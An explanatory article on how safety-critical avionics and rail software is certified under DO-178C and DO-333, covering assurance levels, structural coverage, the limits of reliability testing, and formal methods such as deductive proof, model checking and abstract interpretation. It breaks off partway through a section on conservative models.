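# Certifying safety-critical software with formal methods, and the limits for learning systems

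## How safety-critical software is approved

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that move an airliner's control surfaces, apply a train's brakes or time a pacemaker's pulses. Before such a program is used, its developers must gather evidence that it is fit for the job. Most of that evidence comes from reviews and tests, but some can come from formal methods, which are mathematical notations and analyses used to prove properties of a program or of a model of it.

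Civil aviation has the most settled arrangements for judging this evidence, centred on a standard called DO-178C. They are based on the assumption, set out by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Software that keeps learning in flight does not fit this assumption.

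### What the authority approves

Aviation authorities certify software only as part of the design that uses it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issue type certificates for the designs of aircraft, engines and propellers. For equipment, such as a radio or a display, they can issue an authorisation under a technical standard order. The approval holds only for the exact software version in that design. A company that wants to reuse an old program in a new aircraft has to examine the program's service history and show that it was originally developed rigorously enough for its new role.

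RTCA, an American standards body, published the first DO-178 in 1981 and the current edition, DO-178C, in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent text as ED-12C. Neither document is law. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as one acceptable way to comply with the regulations. An applicant who chooses it must follow all of it and satisfy every objective for the software's level. EASA's counterpart to the circular, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also lets applicants propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it, but few have reason to do so. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* describes compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary route to approval for about two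 decades.

The paperwork begins with a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant states the software's level and how the team will meet each objective. It ends with an accomplishment summary. Between the two, the authority may ask to see any of the requirements, code, test results and review records, or may decide not to examine the details.

### From failure effects to assurance levels

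The work starts with the aircraft rather than its software. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. A malfunction can be more dangerous than a loss, because pilots will notice a blank airspeed display but may not notice one that shows a plausible wrong speed. Each of these outcomes is called a failure condition. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's 2024 circular on system safety for large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a separate probability limit for each class except the mildest.

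| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
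| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E | 0 |

Also, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The probability target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion, still leaves some risk across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years with a system that just meets the target, there is about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and every aircraft carries many such systems.

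A function's development assurance level depends on the worst failure condition it can contribute to, and ranges from A for catastrophic effects down to E. According to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news service, the function has its own level (the FDAL), and so does each hardware or software item that carries it out (the IDAL). ARP4754B, the industry guideline for this step, allows an applicant, within set limits, to give some items a lower level than the function's if independent items back them up.

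Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a chip breaks, combine the rates in a fault tree and compare the result with the target. Software is different because a mistake in a program is present from the first flight rather than developing through wear, and it shows only on the inputs that reach it. The FAA calls such a mistake an "error" rather than a "failure", though it may cause a failure.

Engineers can find the errors in a simple device by testing everything it does. The FAA acknowledges that this does not work for integrated or complex systems, because nobody can determine all their states or run all the tests needed. The agency instead accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when an error could have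 more serious effects.

Rapita Systems, a vendor of software testing tools, gives the objective counts in the table above and, as many guides do, lists a failure rate beside each software level. That rate is the target for the failure condition as a whole, and no objective in DO-178C requires showing that the software achieves it.

### The chain from requirement to machine code

Under DO-178C, developers write a series of documents, each more detailed than the last, and check each one against the one before. *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020), a case study from East China Normal University, follows this whole process for a level A air data computer program. An air data computer calculates quantities such as airspeed from the pressures that probes measure outside the aircraft.

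System requirements come first. One might be that the aircraft must not act on air data from a faulty probe. System engineers allocate part of that requirement to software and give it to the software team, along with the assurance level.

The software team turns the system requirements into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do as seen from outside. In the case study, the program must mark total pressure as invalid if the combination of sensors that measures it fails. But a reading beyond its limit stays valid until it has persisted for ten consecutive cycles, presumably so that a momentary spike does not deprive the crew of airspeed data. Reviewers then compare the high-level requirements with the system requirements and look for ambiguity, contradictions, demands the target computer cannot meet, and anything that no one could test.

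Developers then write low-level requirements and a software architecture, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without more information. Here they would specify a counter, the event that increments it, the event that resets it to zero, and the order in which the modules run. Reviewers check them against the high-level requirements, and later check the source code against the low-level requirements and the architecture. Finally, a compiler and linker turn the source code into executable object code, the binary that runs on the aircraft.

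Every high-level requirement must be traceable to low-level requirements, code and tests, so that nothing the aircraft needs is missing. Every piece of code must also be traceable back to a requirement, so that the program contains nothing that isn't required. Traceability is weaker than compliance, which the case study defines as one item satisfying another, because code can be traceable to a requirement and still implement it wrongly.

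Some requirements, such as the counter's size in memory, come from a design decision rather than a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. The software team must send them to the people who do the safety assessment, who may see a hazard that a programmer would miss.

Testers check the executable code against both layers of requirements. They run some of the tests on the target computer, because a compiler or processor can introduce faults that aren't visible in the source code. They write the tests from the requirements, not the code. For the pressure reading, they would test nine bad cycles, ten bad cycles, and a run with a good reading just before the tenth. They also have to test inputs that should never occur, such as a value no sensor can produce.

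Of the 71 objectives at level A, 43 concern verification, which includes the reviews, analyses and tests just described and checks on the tests themselves. The rest cover planning, development, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. About thirty of the 71 (Rapita counts 33) also require independence, meaning that the person who checks an item is not the person who made it. At level D, most of the inner chain is not required, and the team verifies the program only against its high-level requirements. A supplement, DO-333, adapts the verification objectives for applicants who want to use formal methods.

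### Structural coverage

Tests written from requirements can all pass without running every part of the program. Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure those tests have exercised. A gap may come from a missing test, a missing requirement, code that serves no purpose, or code that is switched off in this installation, and the team has to find out which. Adding a test merely to run the missed code would raise the coverage figure without fixing the underlying cause.

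At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also drive every decision to both true and false. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The other is a check on any object code that the compiler adds and that does not trace to the source.

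A much simplified ground-spoiler control could use the decision (A or B) and C, where A means that the left wheels are on the runway, B that the right wheels are, and C that the pilot has armed the spoilers, the panels that rise from the wing after touchdown. Of the eight possible combinations, decision coverage requires testing only two, such as true-false-true, which deploys the spoilers, and true-false-false, which does not. B is false in both, so both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the right wheels. MC/DC requires four tests.

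| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes with it. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

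Using so few tests can miss an error. Suppose the programmer mistakenly wrote "A or B but not both". All four tests give the same results as before, but the spoilers stay down when the aircraft lands normally on both sets of wheels. A test taken from the requirement would catch this, since landing on both sets of wheels is the ordinary case. Coverage therefore checks a set of tests and is a poor substitute for thinking about what the program should do. Its exact contribution is a matter for study even among specialists. Holloway, who set out to reconstruct the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, made the claims about coverage analysis one of two starting questions.

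### Other industries

Other sectors also grade rigour by danger, though they use numbers differently. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical band. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4, the strictest, means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. For software, however, developers mostly work through tables of techniques that the standard recommends more or less strongly at each level. EN 50128, the European rail software standard, and its 2023 successor EN 50716 also use levels and technique tables, but place more weight on an independent assessor. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has levels from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest, whereas in aviation A is the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen,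 and whether the driver could control it. ISO 26262 also includes MC/DC, which it strongly recommends at ASIL D. Approval differs from aviation more than the engineering does. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no authority reviews the software before sale as the FAA does for aircraft.

### Why nobody measures the failure rate

Testing a finished program for long enough to show that its failure rate is below one in a billion per hour is impractical. Suppose a program fails at a constant unknown rate λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). If testers see no failure in T hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that probability is below 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, the upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. To bring the bound down to one in a billion per hour, T must be about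 3 billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would still need 342 years. These figures assume that the test inputs resemble real flights and that no failure occurs.

In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a harder target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years, but they note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

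They then ruled out the obvious alternatives. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that testers find and fix. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. According to the fitted line, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the common bugs early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system, whose mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total test time rose almost twelvefold.

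Redundancy works well against broken hardware, so another idea was to have separate teams each write a version of the same program and decide the output by majority vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and do so independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But independence cannot be assumed. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Testers also cannot check for independence at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷, about a thousand times more often than independence would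 allow. Even a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures.

Butler and Finelli note one exception to the argument. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can exercise ten times a second, needs only about 16 months of testing. The exception does not help with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second. Faster computers have since made much more simulated testing practical. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this moves the limits, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment can be trusted to recognise a wrong answer. They also complain that readers think they set a fixed limit on what testing can show, when they had claimed that the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

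### What following the process shows

DO-178C contains no test for 10⁻⁹ because such testing is impossible, but meeting its objectives does not show that software achieves 10⁻⁹. Past success with the process is also weaker evidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as an independent trial of a development method. Someone who begins with no opinion of the method and sees *n* successes in *n* projects should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful projects, there is still one chance in twelve that the next falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the first ten products are known to have reached the required reliability and that the eleventh is like them.

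Engineers disagree about whether to assign probabilities to design faults. Some hold that it cannot be done and call for better practices without numbers. Others defend the status quo with arguments like Littlewood and Strigini's own, reasoning that DO-178B was right to certify software without demonstrating 10⁻⁹ because nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions because claiming that one set of practices gives better assurance than another implies a claim about how often accidents will follow, which is a claim about probability. They also criticize IEC 61508, and were astonished that its users had still not agreed on what reliability can be claimed for a system on the grounds that its makers followed the practices for a given SIL.

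The best argument for the present scheme is its safety record. Strigini (2025) counts scheduled air transport among the areas with remarkably safe operation. But redundant equipment, trained crews and cautious design changes also contribute to that record, and it accumulates only after approval. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, accept that aviation software has a good safety record but find that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to make quantification an objective, Ashmore argues, and developers who merely comply may miss a chance to reduce risk.

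Littlewood and Strigini suggest being clearer about what good practice is evidence for. Reviews, careful design and proofs aim to produce a program with no faults. Success in them raises the probability that the program is fault-free, which is a different quantity from a failure rate of one in a billion. Researchers could study this probability, for example by counting how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011, nobody was collecting these figures.

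## What formal analysis can prove about a program

A formal analysis can prove that a program has some property on every run, including runs that no tester would think to try, whereas a passing test shows that the program behaved correctly once, on one set of inputs. The property may be modest, such as never dividing by zero, or it may be the complete relation between a function's inputs and outputs.

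DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The model can be a diagram, a set of requirements or the source code, as long as its notation has an exact mathematical meaning. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a report by Brown, Delseny and colleagues on the drafting of DO-333, explains that an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The report sorts formal methods into deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation.

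### Why every method gives something up

No tool can accept any program, always finish, need no help and always be right. Suppose a tool could determine whether any given program will ever divide by zero. If a division by zero is added as the last instruction of a program that contains no division, the new program divides by zero exactly when the original finishes. The tool could therefore also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can do that. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable, and most questions about what programs do are of this kind.

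Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle check every state. But ten 32-bit variables have about 10⁹⁶ combinations of values, which is too many to check one by one.

A practical tool can miss a real error, which makes it unsound, or warn of an error that cannot happen, which is a false alarm. Sound tools avoid missed errors but can still raise false alarms, which Babu M, Lemerre and colleagues (2024) call the main obstacle to the practical use of software verification. Deductive proof limits false alarms by having people supply part of the argument. Model checking needs a model small enough to explore completely. Abstract interpretation runs automatically on large programs, but its approximations cause false alarms.

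### Deductive proof

In deductive proof, an engineer writes a contract, which states in logic what a piece of code must do, and a tool calculates what must be true for the code to satisfy it. The contract's precondition describes the inputs the code may receive, and its postcondition describes the result the code must then deliver. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) traces the idea to 1969 work by the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare.

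The loop below counts how many of an aircraft's *n* probes, numbered from zero, have failed. The entry bad[i] is true if probe *i* has failed.

```
c = 0;
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (bad[i]) c = c + 1;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The precondition is that *n* is not negative and the list has *n* entries. If F(i) is the number of failed probes among the first *i*, the postcondition is c = F(n).

The tool cannot run the loop for every possible *n*, so the engineer also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and after every pass. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n and c = F(i), where c = F(i) means that the count is right so far. The tool then works backwards through the code. For example, i ≤ n must hold after the instruction i = i + 1, so i + 1 ≤ n must hold before it. This produces purely mathematical statements called proof obligations.

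| Part of the loop | Given | To prove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | n ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 0 = F(0) |
| A pass that meets a failed probe | 0 ≤ i < n, c = F(i), bad[i] true | 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and c + 1 = F(i + 1) |
| A pass that meets a working probe | 0 ≤ i < n, c = F(i), bad[i] false | 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and c = F(i + 1) |
| After the last pass | 0 ≤ i ≤ n, c = F(i), i ≥ n | c = F(n) |

A theorem prover can prove all four obligations. In the last one, *i* is at most *n* and at least *n*, so it equals *n*. By induction, the loop gives the right count for any number of probes. A further obligation is to show that the loop stops, which it does because *n* − *i* drops by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

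If the programmer had typed "i <= n" in the loop's condition, a pass could begin with i = n, and i + 1 ≤ n would be false. The proof would rightly fail, because this loop would read one entry past the end of the list. But the proof also fails for the correct loop if the engineer leaves "i ≤ n" out of the invariant, because the tool then cannot rule out that *i* ends up at n + 3. In both cases the tool reports an obligation it could not prove, and the engineer has to work out whether the error is in the code or the invariant.

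Provers fail to prove some true statements, and an engineer then has to guide them by hand. Brown and colleagues note that a proof can be difficult or impossible to construct, though checking a finished one is usually trivial.

Contracts make the method workable on larger programs. When one function calls another, the tool relies on the called function's contract and ignores its code, so it can check functions one at a time. Moy (2017) writes in *Formal program verification in avionics certification* that this lets deductive tools prove complex properties, though users must write the contracts. Moy manages SPARK, a commercial language and toolset for such proofs, and cites its early use on the control software of the C-130J military transport. Lockheed Martin adopted SPARK for this software in 1997, and BAE Systems later proved critical properties of it during maintenance.

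### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus has used deductive proof since 2002 in place of some unit tests (tests of individual functions). During detailed design, engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts. Programmers then write each function in C, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the function satisfies its contract. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that this "unit proof" replaced some testing of critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M, and that it takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Airbus used Caveat on significant portions of the A380's flight control and guidance unit.

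Unit proof considers each function alone, with stand-ins for the functions it calls, so it misses errors that arise when one function relies on a wrong assumption about what another provides. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009), Souyris, Wiels and colleagues described work at Airbus on proofs that cover a group of functions together. They acknowledged that no cost-effective method could then prove that a whole avionics program meets its requirements.

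By 2018 Airbus was replacing Caveat with a newer tool, Frama-C/WP. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) gives a contract for a real function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The function must read the hardware's status register exactly once and return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "OK" otherwise. The tool proved automatically that the C code meets this contract. It can also check that a contract's cases cover every possible starting state.

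Brahmi and colleagues, half of whom worked at Airbus, estimated that unit proof could handle about 90% of the code, and that about 90% of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had written the loop invariants. Airbus tests the remaining code. The company had not reached its goal of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. The team expected to save about 50% on its first two projects, but did not yet have definite measurements. The toolmakers give a higher figure for automation. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) presents an industrial collaboration to automate Frama-C/WP, and its title gives the improvement.

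### The B method on the Paris Metro

Airbus proves code after programmers have written it, whereas engineers using the B method, which dates from the late 1980s, write the program and its proof together. They begin with an abstract model of what the software must do and make it more concrete in steps, proving at each step that the new model satisfies the previous one.

In the first model of a driverless train, the only requirement might be that the train's permitted speed must not exceed the limit on any section of track it occupies. A later model might calculate the permitted speed with a loop that finds the lowest limit among those sections. The proof obligation is to show that the first model allows every value this loop can produce. The last model is so close to code that engineers can translate it almost directly.

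The best-known example is the automatic train control of line 14, the Paris Metro's first driverless line. Its developers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. CLEARSY, which sells the B toolset Atelier B, reports that no one found a bug in testing or in service after the team completed the proof. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims that the software has been reliable for more than 25 years. It also quotes a manager at RATP, the metro's operator, who wrote in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time".

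The record is impressive, but it comes from a vendor, and undiscovered bugs may remain. Littlewood and Strigini wanted researchers to count how often proved properties later turn out to be false, and one successful line adds only one case to that count. In a 2017 presentation to the International Railway Safety Council, RATP noted that proof covers all possible behaviours while tests only sample them, but that formal methods require rare skills and apply only to the application software or the hardware. The rail standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4, its two strictest levels.

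### Model checking

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach. Engineers supply the possible states, the transitions between them and a property to check. The simplest kind of property is an invariant, which must hold in every reachable state.

Suppose that two computers, left and right, can each move an aircraft's elevator, but must never both do so at once. Each computer is active, on standby or off, and the data link between them is either working or broken, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. At the start, the left computer is active, the right one is on standby and the link is working. The design has three rules:

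- An active or standby computer can fail at any time, and is then off.
- The link can break at any time.
- A standby computer becomes active when it stops receiving the other's signal, whether because the other is off or because the link has broken.

The invariant is that the two computers are never both active. The model checker lists every state one step from the start, then every new state one step from those, and continues until it finds no new ones. It reaches 11 of the 18 possible states, and one of these breaks the invariant. The checker then prints the path to that state, called a counterexample.

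| Step | Event | Left | Right | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | active | standby | working |
| 1 | The link breaks | active | standby | broken |
| 2 | The right computer hears nothing and takes over | active | active | broken |

The designer had treated silence as a sign that the other computer was dead. One remedy is for the standby computer to switch the other one off as it takes over. With this change, the tool reaches ten states, none of which has both computers active. The result holds for every sequence of failures, however long.

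The invariant holds only for the model, in which switching off and taking over happen at the same instant. The new design also has a drawback that the invariant does not cover, since a broken link now makes the right computer shut down a healthy left one. To detect this problem, the designer would have to state and check another property.

The main difficulty is state explosion. Each new component multiplies the number of possible states, so 20 components with three modes each have about 3.5 billion, and adding one 32-bit counter multiplies that by another 4.3 billion. Model checkers store large sets of states compactly, but a complex enough model still exceeds their capacity, and they then give no answer. Engineers can simplify the model, for instance by replacing an exact altitude with "low" or "high", but they must then show that the simpler model still covers everything the real system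 can do.

Model checking therefore suits designs better than finished programs. Airbus did not consider it relevant for checking final source or binary code, Delmas and Souyris write in *Astrée*. But *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* notes that SCADE and Simulink, two widely used graphical design tools, both include model checking. Used early, it can find errors with little effort. In one project in Verimag's *Industrial Case-Studies*, researchers checked 36 safety properties with a tool called Lesar and found that 12 were false. The counterexamples led them to a single design bug. After they fixed it, Lesar proved all the properties in a few minutes.

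### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyzes complete programs by replacing exact values with approximations that are certain to include them. One of the simplest is an interval. In the fragment below, all variables are whole numbers, and *x* comes from a sensor that can only deliver values from 0 to 10.

```
k = x + 5;
y = 100 / k;
if (left) d = -1; else d = 1;
z = y / d;
```

The analyser adds 5 to both ends of the interval [0, 10] and finds that *k* lies in [5, 15], without running the code for each value of *x*. This interval does not contain zero, so the first division is safe. The interval also rules out overflow, even if the program stores *k* in eight bits. The analyser then finds that *y* lies in [6, 20].

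The third line sets *d* to −1 or 1. After the branches meet, the analyser uses the smallest interval that contains both values, [−1, 1]. This interval includes zero, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero in the last line, which is a false alarm because *d* is never zero.

A finer abstraction removes this false alarm. If the analyser keeps the two branches apart until after the division, it has the intervals [−1, −1] and [1, 1], and neither contains zero. Mauborgne and Rival's *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers* describes a systematic way to do this. Applying it everywhere is impractical, since keeping 20 independent branches apart would produce more than a million cases, so the analyser or its user has to choose where the extra precision justifies the extra computation.

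Loops need another approximation, because a flight control program repeats its main loop for hours and an analyser cannot follow every pass. If an interval keeps growing from one pass to the next, the analyser replaces it with a much wider one and checks that further passes stay inside it. This step, called widening, ensures that the analysis finishes, but it can produce intervals much wider than the real range of values.

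### From 467 alarms to none

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building Astrée, an abstract interpreter, in 2001. It checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, overflow, and reading or writing outside an array. Delmas and Souyris, engineers at Airbus, describe using it on a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

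They traced many of the alarms to one operation that the program used repeatedly. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but widening made the output's interval about 200 times as wide. After a second use, the interval covered every number the computer could represent, so Astrée reported a possible overflow. The tool's developers added an option to widen less often, and 327 alarms remained.

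Many of these alarms came from a function that interpolates between entries in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. The neighbours always differed, but Astrée had merged the cases for all table positions, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. Delmas and Souyris had it analyse each position separately, which reduced the alarms to 11.

One of the alarms pointed to a real error. The program checked that two hardware readings were both at least 25, then divided by their sum. But it read the hardware again for the division, and the values could have changed by then, so the check did not rule out division by zero. The engineers eventually eliminated all the alarms.

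Astrée's users had to investigate every alarm, because a real error can hide others. After warning of a bad array access, for example, Astrée continues as if the access had stayed within bounds. But when the program runs, the access might overwrite another variable with zero and cause a division by zero later, which Astrée does not report.

Astrée's developers have published results for two Airbus flight control programs. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in 2003 the tool analysed the A340's primary flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes and proved "completely automatically" that it had no run-time errors. A summary for the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that Astrée analysed the A380's fly-by-wire code in 14 hours without a false alarm. According to the École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically raise false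 alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

Delmas and Souyris's final run worked automatically, but only after they had used a tool specialised for this kind of program, tuned it several times and received a new version from its developers. They warn that any change to the analysed program may make the analysis too imprecise again, and that the supplier may then have to adapt the tool. Extending the tool to programs with several concurrent tasks also took time. After four years of work, that version could analyse 1.6 million lines of Airbus code but still raised many alarms, according to ANR's *INS*, a page from France's research funding agency.

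### Worst-case execution time

A flight control program must also produce its results on time. Engineers need to know the longest time each task can take, but they cannot measure it because they do not know which run is the slowest. Modern processors make this harder. They keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so the time an instruction takes depends on what ran before it.

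Airbus used to time small pieces of code under the worst conditions its engineers could create and then add up the times. On a modern processor, the totals were too high to be useful. In *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program by Abstract Interpretation*, Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues describe the company's switch to aiT, a tool that reads the binary program and uses abstract interpretation to estimate the possible values, cache contents and processor state. It then searches for the slowest path and gives an upper bound on the running time.

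For one program, the bounds were typically about 25% above the longest times engineers measured. The true maximum lies between the measured time and the bound, so the bound may exceed it by much less than 25%. For another program, with more loops and branches, the gap was about 50%. The actual times were confidential. The second program ran with 256 configuration tables, and each took an average of 12 hours to analyze, though many computers could share the work.

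Engineers had to give aiT some information it could not compute, such as the maximum number of passes through certain loops, and a wrong entry could make the bound too low. According to the paper, no one could formally assess whether the tool itself, as opposed to the theory behind it, was sound.

### Using the methods together

Since the methods have different weaknesses, companies combine them. Dassault Aviation tried two of them together on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. Its engineers wanted to show that a few hundred conditions inside the program, mostly limits on values, would hold even with abnormal inputs. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them automatically, and that deductive proof dealt with the rest.

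Airbus also uses one tool to check the assumptions of another. Proofs in Frama-C/WP are easier to automate if the tool can assume that no calculation overflows and that certain pointers never refer to the same memory. Brahmi and colleagues use Astrée to confirm both assumptions. Proofs about exact real numbers are also simpler than proofs about the rounded numbers a computer uses, so the team uses Fluctuat, another abstract interpreter, to show that the rounding errors are small enough to ignore.

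## How a proof earns certification credit under DO-333

In aviation, a proof earns certification credit when the authority accepts it as evidence that the software satisfies an objective of the standard. Applicants had almost no guidance on how to obtain this credit until 2011, when DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, set out the conditions.

### From alternative method to accepted evidence

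DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, briefly mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative method. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explains that this left it entirely up to the applicant to convince the authority. Many of the verification objectives also called explicitly for tests, so a proof that a program never divides by zero might not fit any objective, even if it was stronger evidence than any number of tests.

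Airbus obtained certification credit for formal methods on the A380, but Joyce, who was in the group that drafted DO-333, reports that persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial. Other users complained to the standards bodies. One objected that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project and that the process for getting a proof through certification was poorly documented.

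RTCA and EUROCAE began revising the standard in 2005 and assigned formal methods to one subgroup. Its members included FAA and EASA staff and engineers from Airbus, Dassault and the American avionics maker Rockwell Collins. They were motivated partly by growing discomfort with the limits of testing as airborne software became more complex. Standards in other industries, such as IEC 61508, had already recognised formal methods. RTCA published the subgroup's work as DO-333 in December 2011, together with DO-178C. Applicants can now obtain credit without defending formal methods as an alternative method, as the NASA report *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* points out, but they still have to defend the particular proof.

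The supplement follows DO-178C almost paragraph by paragraph and describes only what changes. Brown and colleagues note that a team can write its requirements in a formal notation, verify them in the usual way and ignore the supplement. A team can also formalise some requirements and leave the rest in English.

### The conditions for credit

The notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and semantics. Syntax determines which expressions are well formed, and semantics determines what each one means. Many engineering diagrams have a clear syntax but vague semantics. For example, a diagram with an arrow from "heading mode" to "navigation mode" may not specify what happens when a second arrow applies at the same instant, so an analysis tool and a programmer could interpret it differently.

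The analysis must be sound, and the applicant has to justify that claim. Joyce points out that soundness depends on the mathematical theory, the tool that implements it, any axioms the engineers add, and their assumptions about the subject. Mistakes in the axioms are easy to make. Suppose one engineer adds the axiom that altitude is never negative, and another adds one that allows for airports below sea level. The two axioms contradict each other, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction, including that the program is correct.

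Some useful tools do not meet this condition. A checker that explores only the first 50 steps of a design may find many errors, but it cannot show that there are none. Joyce also worried that nobody had settled what evidence of soundness an applicant should submit. The drafters left such details open because they wanted the supplement to cover every established kind of formal method and future ones.

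The method must also suit the property. Interval analysis can show that a roll command stays within its limits, but not that the aircraft turns the right way. For some properties, the suitable method is well established. DO-333 lists worst-case execution time and maximum stack usage (the most memory a program needs for temporary data) as reference applications of abstract interpretation, according to *Relation to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells aiT.

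Finally, the applicant must state and justify every assumption, such as the range of the input data or the behaviour of the target computer. In the earlier interval example, dividing by x + 5 was safe because the sensor could deliver only values from 0 to 10. If the sensor can also deliver −5, the divisor can be zero, and the proof no longer shows that the division is safe. The applicant could justify the range from the sensor's specification, or add code that rejects values outside it.

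### When the model leaves something out

A proof applies to a formal model, which is usually less detailed than what it represents. DO-333 therefore calls for a conservative representation, meaning that anything true of the model is also true of the original.

Joyce illustrates this with a power controller. Input x turns the power on, input z turns it off, and input y can also turn it on. If an engineer just deletes y to keep the model simple, the model implies that after z the power stays off until the next x. That is false for the real controller, where y can restore the power.

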